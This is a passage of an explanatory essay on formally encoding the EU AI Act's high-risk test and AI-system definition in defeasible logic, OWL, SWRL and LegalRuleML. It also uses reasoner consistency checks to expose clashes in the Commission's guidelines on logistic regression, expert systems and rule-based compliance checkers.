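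Article 6(1c) adds an exception to the other condition. If a product needs a third-party check solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, the check doesn't satisfy that condition.

### The use route and its filter

Article 6(2) makes the AI systems listed in Annex III high-risk. The annex covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, but only the uses it names within those areas count. Point 4(a), for example, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Some entries have their own exceptions, such as the credit-scoring entry, which excludes tools for detecting financial fraud.

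The test for this route is the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider selling a general assistant cannot avoid this route just by forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service. If the sales material presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. Adding a human reviewer does not change the intended purpose. The reviewer's role can only serve as evidence that the system meets one of the filter's conditions.

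The filter, in Article 6(3), has four conditions. The draft guidelines illustrate each of them, and the examples below come from there.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
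| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) A task preparatory to an assessment | Pointing a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

Condition (c) contains a further exception. The system must not be "meant to replace or influence the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review". A hasty encoder might write DetectsPatterns ∧ ¬InfluencesAssessment, where ∧ means "and". But the last four words permit influence as long as a person properly reviews the result, and the Commission reads them that way, so the formula should be:

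DetectsPatterns ∧ ¬(InfluencesAssessment ∧ ¬ProperReview)

The boundaries between conditions are not always clear. The European Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database because it performs a "narrow procedural" task, but cites point (d), the condition about preparatory tasks. Meeting any one condition is enough for an exemption, so the mistake doesn't change the outcome, but it matters to a provider, who has to record which condition applies and why.

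Even a system that meets a condition is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, which the Act defines by reference to the GDPR, has three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. The person profiled need not be the person affected by the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions could satisfy condition (c), but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An encoding that checked only whether a tool profiled job applicants would misclassify this one.

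### Is one condition enough?

The first sentence of Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm", including by not materially influencing decisions. Under the next sentence, this exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". It is unclear whether the absence of significant risk is a separate test.

Let N stand for "poses no significant risk", C for "meets at least one of the four conditions" and H for "is high-risk". Taken word for word, the second sentence makes the first one conditional:

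C → (N → ¬H), which is equivalent to (C ∧ N) → ¬H

On this reading, a provider has to pass two tests. Alternatively, the legislators might have meant the four conditions to define "no significant risk", in which case meeting any one of them is enough for an exemption (C → ¬H). A third possibility is that the conditions are only examples, and any system that poses no significant risk is exempt (N → ¬H).

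The draft guidelines adopt the second reading. They describe the conditions as exhaustive and as alternatives, with "no separate or independent assessment" of risk. Article 6(6) also counts against the third reading. It allows the Commission to add conditions when there is reliable evidence of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, a power it would hardly need if such systems were already exempt.

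The choice between the first two readings matters for a tool that detects duplicate files among asylum applications. Recital 53, which explains the filter, lists duplicate detection as a narrow procedural task. But if the tool mistakenly merges the files of two people with the same name, one of them could lose a claim. The tool is exempt on the Commission's reading, and the draft allows for the possibility that some risk may remain, but on the literal reading someone would still have to assess that risk.

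In practice the two readings differ less than their formulas do. The Commission also wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the decision. Its reasoning about the bar-membership checker follows that advice by relying partly on the fact that the tool does not materially shape the selection of candidates. Anyone who enters "narrow procedural task" as a fact is therefore expected to have already considered the system's influence on the decision.

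The draft is not binding. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). An encoder can reasonably follow the Commission's reading for now but keep N in the vocabulary. If the Court of Justice later prefers the literal reading, the encoder only has to add one condition to one rule.

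### Three rules and two priorities

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes Annex III systems as "initially considered high risk". Defeasible logic is a way of making "initially" precise. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, define a defeasible theory as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and > is a relation that ranks some rules above others. The rules come in three types:

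- A strict rule (→) always yields its conclusion when its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) yields its conclusion unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

The use route needs only defeasible rules:

r₁: AnnexIIIUse(x) ⇒ HighRiskByUse(x)

r₂: AnnexIIIUse(x), MeetsFilterCondition(x) ⇒ ¬HighRiskByUse(x)

r₃: AnnexIIIUse(x), ProfilesPeople(x) ⇒ HighRiskByUse(x)

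with r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂

The logic derives a conclusion q that is not already a fact only if it can prove the conditions of some rule for q. Every rule for ¬q must also be either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for q. If rules for both q and ¬q apply and neither side overrides the other, the logic concludes neither. It therefore never derives a contradiction from competing defeasible rules. A program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory.

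Ordinary contracts have the same structure. In Lam and Hashmi's example, a supplier gives no discount on special orders, premium customers get one anyway, and goods on promotion are never discounted, even for premium customers. These rules match the three above, with "discount" replacing "not high-risk", and have the same two priorities.

Two details of the encoding are easy to get wrong. The first is the condition AnnexIIIUse(x) in r₃. Without it, profiling alone would make a system high-risk, even a film recommendation service. The second is the choice of conclusion for each route. Article 6(3) opens with "By derogation from paragraph 2", so its exception applies only to the use route. Suppose the rules for both routes concluded HighRisk(x), and a system that was high-risk as a medical device also met a filter condition for an Annex III use. The filter would then compete with the product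 rule. If both were defeasible and unranked, the logic would reach no conclusion about a system that the Act plainly treats as high-risk. Giving each route its own conclusion avoids this, and two further rules then derive HighRisk(x) from either one. The amending regulation covers such overlaps by specifying which assessment procedure a provider follows when a system falls under both annexes.

Under Article 6(3), a profiling system in Annex III is "always" high-risk, so an encoder might prefer to make r₃ strict. That would be faithful to the text, and the rule would probably not need revising. The Commission can add, modify or delete filter conditions through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but it cannot use them to change the sentence on profiling.

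### Sorting job applications by completeness

Suppose a company sells a tool that checks whether job applications are complete. Under the draft guidelines' broad reading of "analyse and filter job applications", the tool's purpose falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, so r₁ applies. Whether the tool counts as high-risk then depends on what else it does.

| Version of the tool | Applicable rules | Result for the use route |
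|---|---|---|
| Flags missing fields and returns the form to the applicant | r₁, r₂ | Not high-risk |
| Does the same, and predicts which applicants will reply late so that it can time reminders | r₁, r₂, r₃ | High-risk |
| Ranks applications for the recruiter from most to least complete | r₁ | High-risk |

For the first version, r₁ and r₂ conflict, and r₂ overrides r₁ because it has priority. The facts support r₂ because the Commission, in a passage about visa files, gives nearly the same tool as an example of a narrow procedural task.

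The second version uses personal data to predict how someone will behave, so it performs profiling. Timing reminders is arguably still a narrow procedural task, but the system is high-risk either way because r₃ defeats r₂. If the encoder had forgotten to state r₃ > r₂, the logic would derive neither result, because neither of the rules for "high-risk", r₁ and r₃, would outrank r₂, and r₂ would not outrank r₃. The missing priority would therefore leave the system unclassified without producing a visible error.

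The third version involves no profiling, since missing pages are a fact about an application and not a judgement about a person. It probably still fails the filter because, under the draft guidelines, attributing a score or ranking to the data is likely to affect the assessment too much to count as a narrow procedural task. Recruiters with 500 applications may never reach the bottom of the list. The outcome therefore depends on whether "sorts" in a product description means sorting into two folders or sorting into an order, and the two must be recorded as different facts.

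The draft guidelines also add an exception that Article 6(3) does not state. A tool that meets a filter condition is still high-risk if it is part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence individual decisions. If the first version of the checker passes its flags to a program that ranks candidates, the exemption is lost. An encoder who accepts this can add one rule and one priority:

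r₄: AnnexIIIUse(x), PartOf(x, y), InfluencesDecisions(y) ⇒ HighRiskByUse(x), with r₄ > r₂

The first three rules stay as they were, and anyone who thinks that the Commission has gone beyond the text can remove r₄ again.

The documentation expected from providers follows the same structure. According to the draft guidelines, a provider who relies on the filter should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III (why r₁ applies), which filter condition it meets and why (why r₂ applies), and why it does not perform profiling (why r₃ does not apply).

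### One OWL definition, or SWRL rules

OWL has no priorities. The obvious translation of r₁ and r₂ into OWL axioms, where *AnnexIIISystem* is the class of AI systems with a use in Annex III, is:

AnnexIIISystem ⊑ HighRiskByUse

AnnexIIISystem ⊓ MeetsFilterCondition ⊑ ¬HighRiskByUse

Any system that met a filter condition would then have to be both high-risk and not high-risk. The class AnnexIIISystem ⊓ MeetsFilterCondition is therefore unsatisfiable, like *Piano* in the storeroom, and adding the completeness checker to it would make the whole ontology inconsistent.

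To avoid this, the encoder has to work out the effect of all the exceptions in advance and build them into one definition:

HighRiskByUse ≡ AnnexIIISystem ⊓ (¬MeetsFilterCondition ⊔ ∃profiles.NaturalPerson)

In words, a system is high-risk by use if it has an Annex III use and either fails the filter or profiles someone. For the three versions of the checker, this gives the same results as the defeasible rules, provided that someone has entered every relevant fact. (The two approaches part ways when facts are missing, because the OWL reasoner needs proof that the filter does not apply, while r₁ holds until somebody proves that it does.)

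The single definition is workable for a test with only two layers of exceptions. It is compact, and it allows a consistency check to cover the whole test. New filter conditions only change the definition of *MeetsFilterCondition*. Exceptions from other documents are harder to add. Adding the Commission's rule on larger systems means editing the main definition to insert a third alternative in the right bracket, and the formula does not distinguish the part that comes from the regulation from the part that comes from non-binding guidance. It also does not preserve the order of the argument. A lawyer can recognise Article 6(2) and the two steps of Article 6(3) in r₁ to r₃, but the OWL definition combines them into a single condition.

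SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if-then rules to OWL, and people often suggest it for legal conditions that OWL cannot express. It can, for instance, require that two components feed the same decision, by using the same variable twice:

feeds(?x, ?d) ∧ feeds(?y, ?d) ∧ HiringDecision(?d) → jointlyInfluence(?x, ?y)

SWRL allows richer conditions, but a SWRL rule must still be true in every model, just like an OWL axiom. It has no priorities, and no later rule can override it. If an encoder writes r₁ and r₂ in SWRL, the completeness checker produces the same contradiction as before. The encoder has to write the exceptions into the conditions of the first rule, which again means working out their combined effect by hand.

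Some software ranks the Act's categories instead of its rules. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with 14 rules, each a plain conjunction of conditions from a vocabulary of 22. If rules for several categories apply, the classifier picks the first that applies in a fixed order: prohibited, high-risk, limited risk, minimal risk. This order cannot represent the filter, which needs an exemption to override a high-risk result. Such a design has to encode the exemption as a negative condition inside the high-risk rule, as in OWL.

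The same classifier treats its conditions as matters of degree, giving each a confidence between 0 and 1, and applies a rule if the combined score exceeds 0.5. The result depends on the formula used to combine the scores. With two conditions at 0.7 each, taking the minimum gives 0.7 and the rule applies, while multiplying them gives 0.49 and it does not. Nothing in Article 6 favours one formula over the other. The paper compares three formulas on 1,035 descriptions of AI systems, but its lead author, an engineer, set the correct labels without independent legal review, so the comparison is weak evidence of which formula best reflects the law.

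### Duties and breaches in LegalRuleML

So far the rules have only sorted systems into categories. A fuller encoding also has to represent what people must do as a result, in a format that different programs can exchange. LegalRuleML, an XML standard approved by the standards body OASIS in August 2021, meets both needs. *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) lists defeasible rules, obligations, permissions, prohibitions and rights among the things the standard can represent.

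LegalRuleML has two main kinds of rule. Constitutive statements specify what counts as what, and prescriptive statements specify what someone must, may or must not do. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022) explain in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* that, of the two, only prescriptive statements can have deontic operators, such as Obligation, Permission and Prohibition, in their conclusions.

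All of r₁ to r₃ are constitutive. The wording of the Act disguises this, because Article 6(2) says that Annex III systems "shall be considered to be high-risk", and "shall" usually signals a duty. Here it imposes none, and software that turned every "shall" into an obligation would misread the provision. Article 6(4), on the other hand, is prescriptive, since it contains the provider's duties to document an exemption and to register the system. In simplified notation:

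ConsidersExempt(p, x) ⇒ Obligation Document(p, x)

Under Article 6(6), the Commission "is empowered" to add or modify filter conditions. This is closer to a permission than an obligation, though strictly it is a legal power, since without it the Commission could not change the law. Article 6(7) imposes an obligation, since the Commission "shall" delete a condition when reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

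LegalRuleML has an override element for priorities, which names the stronger rule and the weaker one. The encoder would write two of these elements for the use route, one for r₂ over r₁ and one for r₃ over r₂.

It also has elements for what happens after a breach. A penalty statement describes a sanction, and a reparation statement links that sanction to the duty whose violation triggers it. For example, if a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk rules, market surveillance authorities can impose penalties under Article 99. The encoder would write the fine as a penalty statement and use a reparation statement to link it to the duties the provider evaded.

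OASIS places domain ontologies outside the scope of the standard, so a separate ontology still has to supply the definitions from Article 3. OASIS also notes that the ontology needs rules, because without them legal concepts "constitute just a taxonomy".

### Running the rules

A LegalRuleML document does not run by itself. Lam and Hashmi made an early attempt to make such documents executable by translating them into modal defeasible logic, which adds operators for obligations and similar notions to the defeasible logic described above. Their running example is a contract for an application server, with a clause that requires the purchaser to pay on receipt of the invoice. LegalRuleML represents this requirement as an atom, *pay*, with its participants, inside an obligation element. The translation turns it into a single expression of the form OBL pay(…), which an existing reasoning engine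 can use.

Their logic also has an operator, ⊗, for duties that arise when someone breaks an earlier one. Under the contract, the supplier must replace damaged goods within three days or else refund the purchaser and pay a penalty of $1,000:

DamagedGoods ⇒ Obligation (Replace ⊗ RefundAndPay)

The refund becomes due only if the supplier fails to replace the goods. Lam and Hashmi describe the items in such a chain as a first choice, a second choice and so on, which suits a contract better than it suits the AI Act. Encoding the Act's fines as Comply ⊗ PayFine would suggest that paying is an acceptable second choice. The authorities can also require the provider to bring the system into compliance, so the original duty must still apply after the breach.

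Steen and Fuenmayor object that Lam and Hashmi's translation ties LegalRuleML to one logic, although the standard deliberately prescribes none. A puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the choice matters. Suppose that you ought to help your neighbours; that if you help them, you ought to tell them you are coming; that if you do not help them, you ought not to tell them; and that you do not help them. The four statements seem perfectly compatible. Write h for helping, t for telling and O for "it ought to be that", and one natural translation is:

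O h; O(h → t); ¬h → O ¬t; ¬h

In standard deontic logic, the first two formulas imply O t, and the last two imply O ¬t. But in that logic whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so O t and O ¬t cannot both be true. The translation is therefore inconsistent, and every obligation follows from it. Logics with a two-place operator, where O(t | h) means that t ought to be the case given h, avoid this problem, though Steen and Fuenmayor add that no known system solves all such puzzles. These puzzles can arise in formalizing the AI Act because it also imposes duties on people who have already breached one, such as the corrective action that authorities can demand from a provider who misused the filter.

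Their alternative leaves the choice of logic open for longer. They translate parts of LegalRuleML into an intermediate language based on TPTP, a common input format for automated theorem provers, and from there into whichever logic the user selects. They demonstrate this with three logics and provide an open-source prototype. Because general-purpose provers do the reasoning, nobody has to build a new engine for each deontic logic.

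Other work focuses on the exceptions. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) compares two ways to execute rules with priorities. One uses classical logic and SMT solvers, programs that check whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The other uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. The paper also mentions Turnip, a system by Guido Governatori and colleagues that combines defeasible and deontic logic. Governatori is a co-chair of the OASIS committee behind LegalRuleML.

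Almost any of these tools would be more than enough for the high-risk test, since its three constitutive rules and two priorities involve no deontic operators. Choosing a tool is harder for the duties that follow from a high-risk result. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) lists the modalities in the relevant parts of the Act and examines which logics could represent them. It uses LogiKEy, a framework that embeds different logics in higher-order logic so that researchers can test them against the same legal text before choosing one.

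## What a consistency check finds and misses

A reasoner can prove that a set of definitions cannot all be true. When the definitions encode a law, the contradiction comes from the encoder's mistakes at least as often as from the legislators'. To tell whose mistake it is, one has to know how the reasoner reaches its result.

### Looking for a model

Most OWL reasoners try to build a model, a state of the world in which every axiom and every recorded fact holds. Motik, Shearer and Horrocks (2014), in *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics*, list the rules of the usual method, the tableau. Each rule takes a statement about an object and writes out what it requires:

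- A ⊓ B: add both A and B.
- A ⊔ B: try one of them, and come back to the other if the first fails.
- ∃hasPart.String: create a new object, make it a string, and link it as a part.
- ∀hasPart.C ("all its parts are Cs"): add C to every part created so far.
- The axiom A ⊑ B: for each object, choose between "it is not an A" and "it is a B".

An attempt to build a model fails when some object both belongs to a class and does not belong to it, which logicians call a clash. If no more rules apply and there is no clash, the reasoner has found a model.

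The storeroom ontology uses all of these rules when it includes the fifth axiom, that nothing is both a string instrument and a percussion instrument. To check whether *Piano* can have members, the reasoner creates a hypothetical piano p.

1. The axiom about pianos allows two options: p is not a piano, or p is an instrument that has a string and sounds by striking. The option "not a piano" clashes at once.
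2. The reasoner creates a string t that is part of p, and an act of striking u that makes p sound.
3. By the definition of string instruments, either p is not an instrument, or none of its parts is a string, or p is a string instrument. Only the last option fits what the reasoner has already written about p and t.
4. In the same way, the definition of percussion instruments makes p a percussion instrument.
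5. The fifth axiom requires p to lack one of these two memberships, and either choice clashes.

No options remain, so no model contains a piano. Reasoners answer most other questions by the same search. According to *Optimizing SPARQL Query Answering over OWL Ontologies* (2014), they usually test whether a statement follows from an ontology by adding its negation and searching for a model. For example, to prove that every violin is a string instrument, a reasoner adds a violin that isn't a string instrument and finds that no model can contain it.

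A consistency test looks for contradictions starting from the recorded facts, whereas a test for unsatisfiable classes starts by assuming that a class has a member, and has to run once for each class. An encoded statute usually contains definitions but no cases, so a consistency test alone would pass almost regardless of what the definitions were.

Testing every named class can still miss a contradiction, because the tools normally don't test unnamed combinations of classes. For example, the faulty OWL translation of the Article 6(3) filter made exempt systems both high-risk and not high-risk. In that translation, *AnnexIIISystem* and *MeetsFilterCondition* can each have members, but their overlap is empty. The encoder would get no warning until somebody named the overlap or entered a system that belonged to both.

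### Finding the axioms behind a clash

In an ontology with 500 axioms, it is not much help to learn that *Piano* is unsatisfiable. Debugging tools therefore look for a justification, a smallest set of axioms that produces the unwanted result. With ⊨ for "entails", a set J is a justification for a statement η in an ontology O if

J ⊆ O, J ⊨ η, and no proper subset of J entails η.

The justification for Piano ⊑ ⊥ consists of the axiom about pianos, the two definitions and the fifth axiom. It does not include the axiom about violins. A simple way to find a justification is to remove each axiom in turn, test again, and put the axiom back only if the clash has disappeared. The axioms left after one pass form a justification.

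Deleting any one axiom from a justification breaks that proof of the clash, but a clash can have several justifications, and a repair has to break all of them. Each justification is also worth reading when encoding law, because it is a complete argument that the text conflicts, and a lawyer can dispute any of its steps.

### What the search costs

Reasoning in the full language, OWL 2 DL, is complete for N2EXPTIME, the class of problems that a machine could solve in doubly exponential time if it always guessed right. Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2ⁿ), which has 309 digits when n is 10.

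Motik and colleagues trace the difficulty to two sources. One is choice. Suppose an encoder decides that anything with an AI system as a component is itself an AI system:

∃hasComponent.AISystem ⊑ AISystem

A tableau reasoner treats this as a choice for every object. In a machine with 30 nested components, a reasoner that makes these choices in an unlucky order must redo all the later ones whenever it revises an earlier one, and 30 two-way choices have about a billion combinations. No guessing is needed, because one can start at the innermost component and work outwards. HermiT, the reasoner that Motik and colleagues built, applies such axioms directly as rules.

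The other source is the ∃ rule, which creates new objects. If every model of some kind learned from the outputs of another model of that kind, the reasoner would keep adding models forever unless something stopped it. A technique called blocking stops it when a new object and its predecessor match an earlier pair, but the structure can be enormous by then.

OWL 2 EL, a restricted version of the language, keeps ⊓, ∃ and disjointness but drops ⊔, ¬ and ∀, and its main reasoning tasks take only polynomial time. Part of the high-risk test fits into it:

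AnnexIIISystem ⊓ ∃profiles.NaturalPerson ⊑ HighRiskByUse

The other part, for systems that don't meet the filter, needs negation, which OWL 2 EL lacks. An encoder could add a class *FailsFilter*, disjoint from *MeetsFilterCondition*, but would then have to enter its members by hand. OWL 2 EL also cannot express the compute thresholds for general-purpose models, because it has no way to state "more than 10²³". But an encoding of the Act's categories would probably need only hundreds of axioms, compared with hundreds of thousands in medical vocabularies, so reasoning in the full language is likely to be practical.

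### The systems that the Commission excludes

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are worth checking for consistency because they list techniques that count as AI and then exclude four groups of systems, some of which have "the capacity to infer in a narrow manner".

| Excluded group | Commission's reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | They do not go beyond basic data processing | Machine learning that speeds up the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast |
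| Basic data processing | Fixed human-programmed rules, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage | A database query for last month's customers |
| Classical heuristics | Predefined rules instead of learning from data | A chess program that uses minimax search |
| Simple prediction systems | A basic statistical rule could match their performance | Last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow |

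Some of these are hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, and minimax is a search method. The exclusion of simple prediction systems depends on performance, so, taken literally, it would also cover a deep neural network that predicts a shop's sales no better than the average does. Encoding this exclusion would require comparing the system with another that nobody has built.

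### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, and banks have used it for decades. Three axioms are enough for a clash:

(a) LogisticRegressionSystem ⊑ SupervisedLearningSystem

(b) SupervisedLearningSystem ⊑ AISystem

(c) LogisticRegressionSystem ⊑ ¬AISystem

Axiom (a) is a fact about statistics. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer, in this case past borrowers labelled by whether they defaulted. Axiom (b) comes from paragraphs 32 to 34 of the guidelines, where the European Commission presents supervised learning as an AI technique and mentions spam filters and fraud detection. Axiom (c) comes from paragraph 42, on mathematical optimisation. Together the three axioms make *LogisticRegressionSystem* unsatisfiable, so the ontology becomes inconsistent when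 a bank enters its first scorecard.

The justification contains all three axioms, so at least one must be removed. Axiom (b) is the obvious candidate, because it claims more than the guidelines do. The Commission lists supervised learning among the techniques that enable inference, but acknowledges in paragraph 41 that some systems with a capacity to infer fall outside the definition. Axiom (b) states the general rule without these exceptions. So far, the conflict is the encoder's error, and the encoder can remove it by using a defeasible rule and ranking the exclusions above it.

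Axiom (c) is doubtful too. Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself, or only software that speeds it up. The examples that follow favour the narrower reading, since they describe machine learning that makes some other computation faster or more efficient. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on public lists of government algorithms, takes the broader reading and treats regression as an explicit example of non-AI.

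Bank supervisors have not found paragraph 42 clear either. ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) that oversees the euro area's large banks, wrote in November 2025 that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) cited paragraph 42 but still asked for linear and logistic regression to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when banks use them alone for credit scoring, because a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how they work. The ECB would not have needed to ask for this if paragraph 42 had clearly settled the matter.

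With the narrower reading, axiom (c) no longer applies to ordinary scorecards and the clash over them is gone. Another clash survives on either reading. According to the AI Act's *Recital 12*, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing". In paragraph 42 the Commission writes that the excluded models have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing:

CapableOfInferring ⊑ BeyondBasicProcessing

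ExcludedOptimiser ⊑ CapableOfInferring ⊓ ¬BeyondBasicProcessing

*ExcludedOptimiser* cannot have any members. Poretschkin noticed the same conflict without a reasoner and calls the guidelines' explanations "a bit confusing". An encoder could split *CapableOfInferring* into a narrow and a full sense, and the phrase "in a narrow manner" in paragraph 41 gives some support for this, but it would repair the guidelines rather than encode them. The description of basic data processing in paragraph 46 also needs repair, because it rules out learning at any stage, while paragraph 42 puts some "machine learning-based models" in the excluded group. The Act's recital and definition are compatible, so the fault here lies in the Commission's guidelines. Since these are not binding, the Act takes precedence.

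Axiom (c) has a further problem that would never show up as a clash. *LogisticRegressionSystem* is the wrong class to make a rule about, whether the rule includes its members or excludes them, because its members can differ in their level of inference. Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same records of 150,000 borrowers, both with logistic regression as the final step. For one card, an algorithm decided where to divide income and other variables into bands and which variables to keep, while people made these decisions for the other. The results are nearly identical. A borrower with a single payment 30 to 59 days late loses 13 points on the automated card and 14 on the manual one. On a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cards score 0.852 and 0.850. Yet on Poretschkin's scale of inference, the automated card reaches level 3 and the manual card only the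 disputed level 1.

### Medical expert systems

In paragraph 39, the European Commission names "early generation expert systems intended for medical diagnosis" as a prominent example of AI. In paragraph 55, it contrasts the AI in self-driving cars with less capable software, "such as certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The result of a consistency check depends on how much each passage covers. In the table, e stands for an unnamed system.

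| Reading | Encoding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages cover all medical expert systems | MedicalExpertSystem ⊑ AISystem; MedicalExpertSystem ⊑ ¬AISystem | The class is unsatisfiable, but the ontology is consistent |
| Paragraph 39 covers all of them; paragraph 55 asserts that some are not AI | MedicalExpertSystem ⊑ AISystem; e is a medical expert system and not an AI system | The ontology is inconsistent at once |
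| Paragraph 39 covers only early diagnostic systems; paragraph 55 asserts that some medical expert systems are not AI | EarlyDiagnosticSystem ⊑ AISystem; e is a medical expert system and not an AI system | Consistent, and e is not an early diagnostic system |

The last reading is closest to the text, so if there is an inconsistency here, the encoder introduced it by dropping either "certain" or the description "early generation … intended for medical diagnosis". Both are easy to lose when turning a sentence into a class name.

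However, the consistent encoding is not much use to a hospital, because paragraph 55 identifies the medical expert systems that fall outside the definition only as "non-AI", which is circular. Perhaps the Commission meant programs that look up a dose in a fixed table. Someone encoding the definition could add that condition, but it would be a guess, and the encoding would pass the check with or without it.

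### A compliance checker that checks itself

A compliance checker built on an OWL reasoner would plausibly be an AI system itself, since paragraph 39 counts deductive engines as AI techniques. But recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and people wrote every axiom. An encoder who takes both passages at face value gets:

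ComplianceChecker ⊑ ∃uses.DeductiveEngine

∃uses.DeductiveEngine ⊑ AISystem

ComplianceChecker ⊑ HumanRulesOnly

HumanRulesOnly ⊑ ¬AISystem

*ComplianceChecker* is unsatisfiable, and the justification contains all four axioms. One way to resolve this is to deny that the checker belongs in *HumanRulesOnly*. On this reading, the recital covers rules that directly trigger operations, such as "if a field is empty, return the form", not knowledge from which software derives conclusions that nobody wrote down. The European Commission supports this reading in paragraph 46, which describes the excluded systems as working without AI techniques "such as machine learning or logic-based inference". The checker would then be an AI system.

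The first view is stronger, at least while the guidelines stand. The opposite view is that a reasoner adds nothing of its own, because the axioms and the entered facts already fix every conclusion. That is true of any sound deductive system, including the early medical expert systems, so this view would also exclude them, which contradicts the Commission's example.

A programmer could turn the checker's ontology into a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that gives the same answer whenever the user can answer all of them. That version has no deductive engine and looks like basic data processing. If the checker counts as an AI system because it has such an engine, the definition would cover the checker but not the fixed questions. This hardly matters for a company that checks its own products, because most AI systems carry few or no duties. It matters more for software that decides who is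 eligible for public benefits, a use that Annex III lists, because an agency could then avoid registration by choosing a plainer programming technique. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana that if the definition leaves out rule-based automation, scoring and eligibility programs that carry substantial risks would not have to appear in the EU's database.

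In this case the clash comes from the law, because Recital 12 includes knowledge-based approaches and excludes human-made rules without explaining how the two relate. An encoding can avoid the clash only by choosing an interpretation.

### Errors that pass

A consistency check tests only whether the axioms have at least one model, and a wrong encoding can easily have one. Suppose an encoder writes HighRiskByUse ⊑ AnnexIIISystem where the Act requires the reverse inclusion. This causes no contradiction, but the reasoner will never conclude that anything is high-risk. Deleting axioms cannot cause a contradiction either, since every model of the larger set is also a model of the smaller one. An ontology with no axioms is consistent, so an encoder can always pass the check by removing whichever axioms clash.

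An ontology always passes a consistency check if its axioms relate named classes using only subclass (⊑), intersection (⊓), union (⊔) and existential restriction (∃). A single object that belongs to every class and is related to itself by every property satisfies all such axioms, so passing the check gives no information about the law. An inconsistency can arise only if the ontology also uses constructs such as negation, disjointness or number restrictions.

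Undefined terms have a similar effect. Deriving the clash over logistic regression required axiom (a), that logistic regression is a form of supervised learning, which the guidelines never state. An encoder who worked strictly from the text might enter the two terms as unconnected classes, and the reasoner would miss the clash. It could also miss conflicts if two people encoded "basic data processing" under different class names, one working from the recital and the other from the guidelines. A check can find more conflicts when the vocabulary is better connected, so a careless encoding may appear more consistent than a thorough one.

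A partial remedy is to test the encoding against cases with known answers. Some tests could come from the Commission's examples, such as checking that the ontology entails that a spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system and that a sales dashboard is not. Including a high-risk system in the tests would expose the reversed inclusion. Testing would not help with cases like logistic regression, where there is no agreed answer.

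### Duties that cannot both be met

The clashes so far have concerned what things are, but laws can also conflict in what they require people to do, and OWL detects such conflicts poorly. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) distinguishes conflicts from contradictions. If a building is on fire and there is a sandstorm outside, a person inside may have one duty to leave and another not to leave. These duties conflict, and she will breach one of them whatever she does. The situation is still possible, whereas a contradiction describes no possible situation.

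Standard deontic logic treats the two duties as a contradiction, which Robaldo and Pozzato consider a mistake. OWL goes wrong in the other direction. It has no operator for obligations, so an encoder would typically record each duty as an ordinary relation between a person and an action:

obligedTo(anna, leaving)

obligedTo(anna, staying)

These two facts can both be true even if the ontology also contains an axiom that nobody can both leave and stay, so the reasoner reports no inconsistency.

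One could instead encode each duty as a statement about what people do, for instance Occupant ⊑ ∃does.Leaving. The conflict would then cause a clash, but so would every breach, because the axiom rules out an occupant who stays. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the example of Jade, who has a duty to drive on the left but drives on the right. This description is consistent even though Jade is not complying. An encoding of the AI Act must also allow for breaches, because Article 99 provides fines for them.

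A compromise is to write the duties as conditions on a class of people who comply:

Compliant ⊑ ∃does.Leaving

Compliant ⊑ ¬∃does.Leaving

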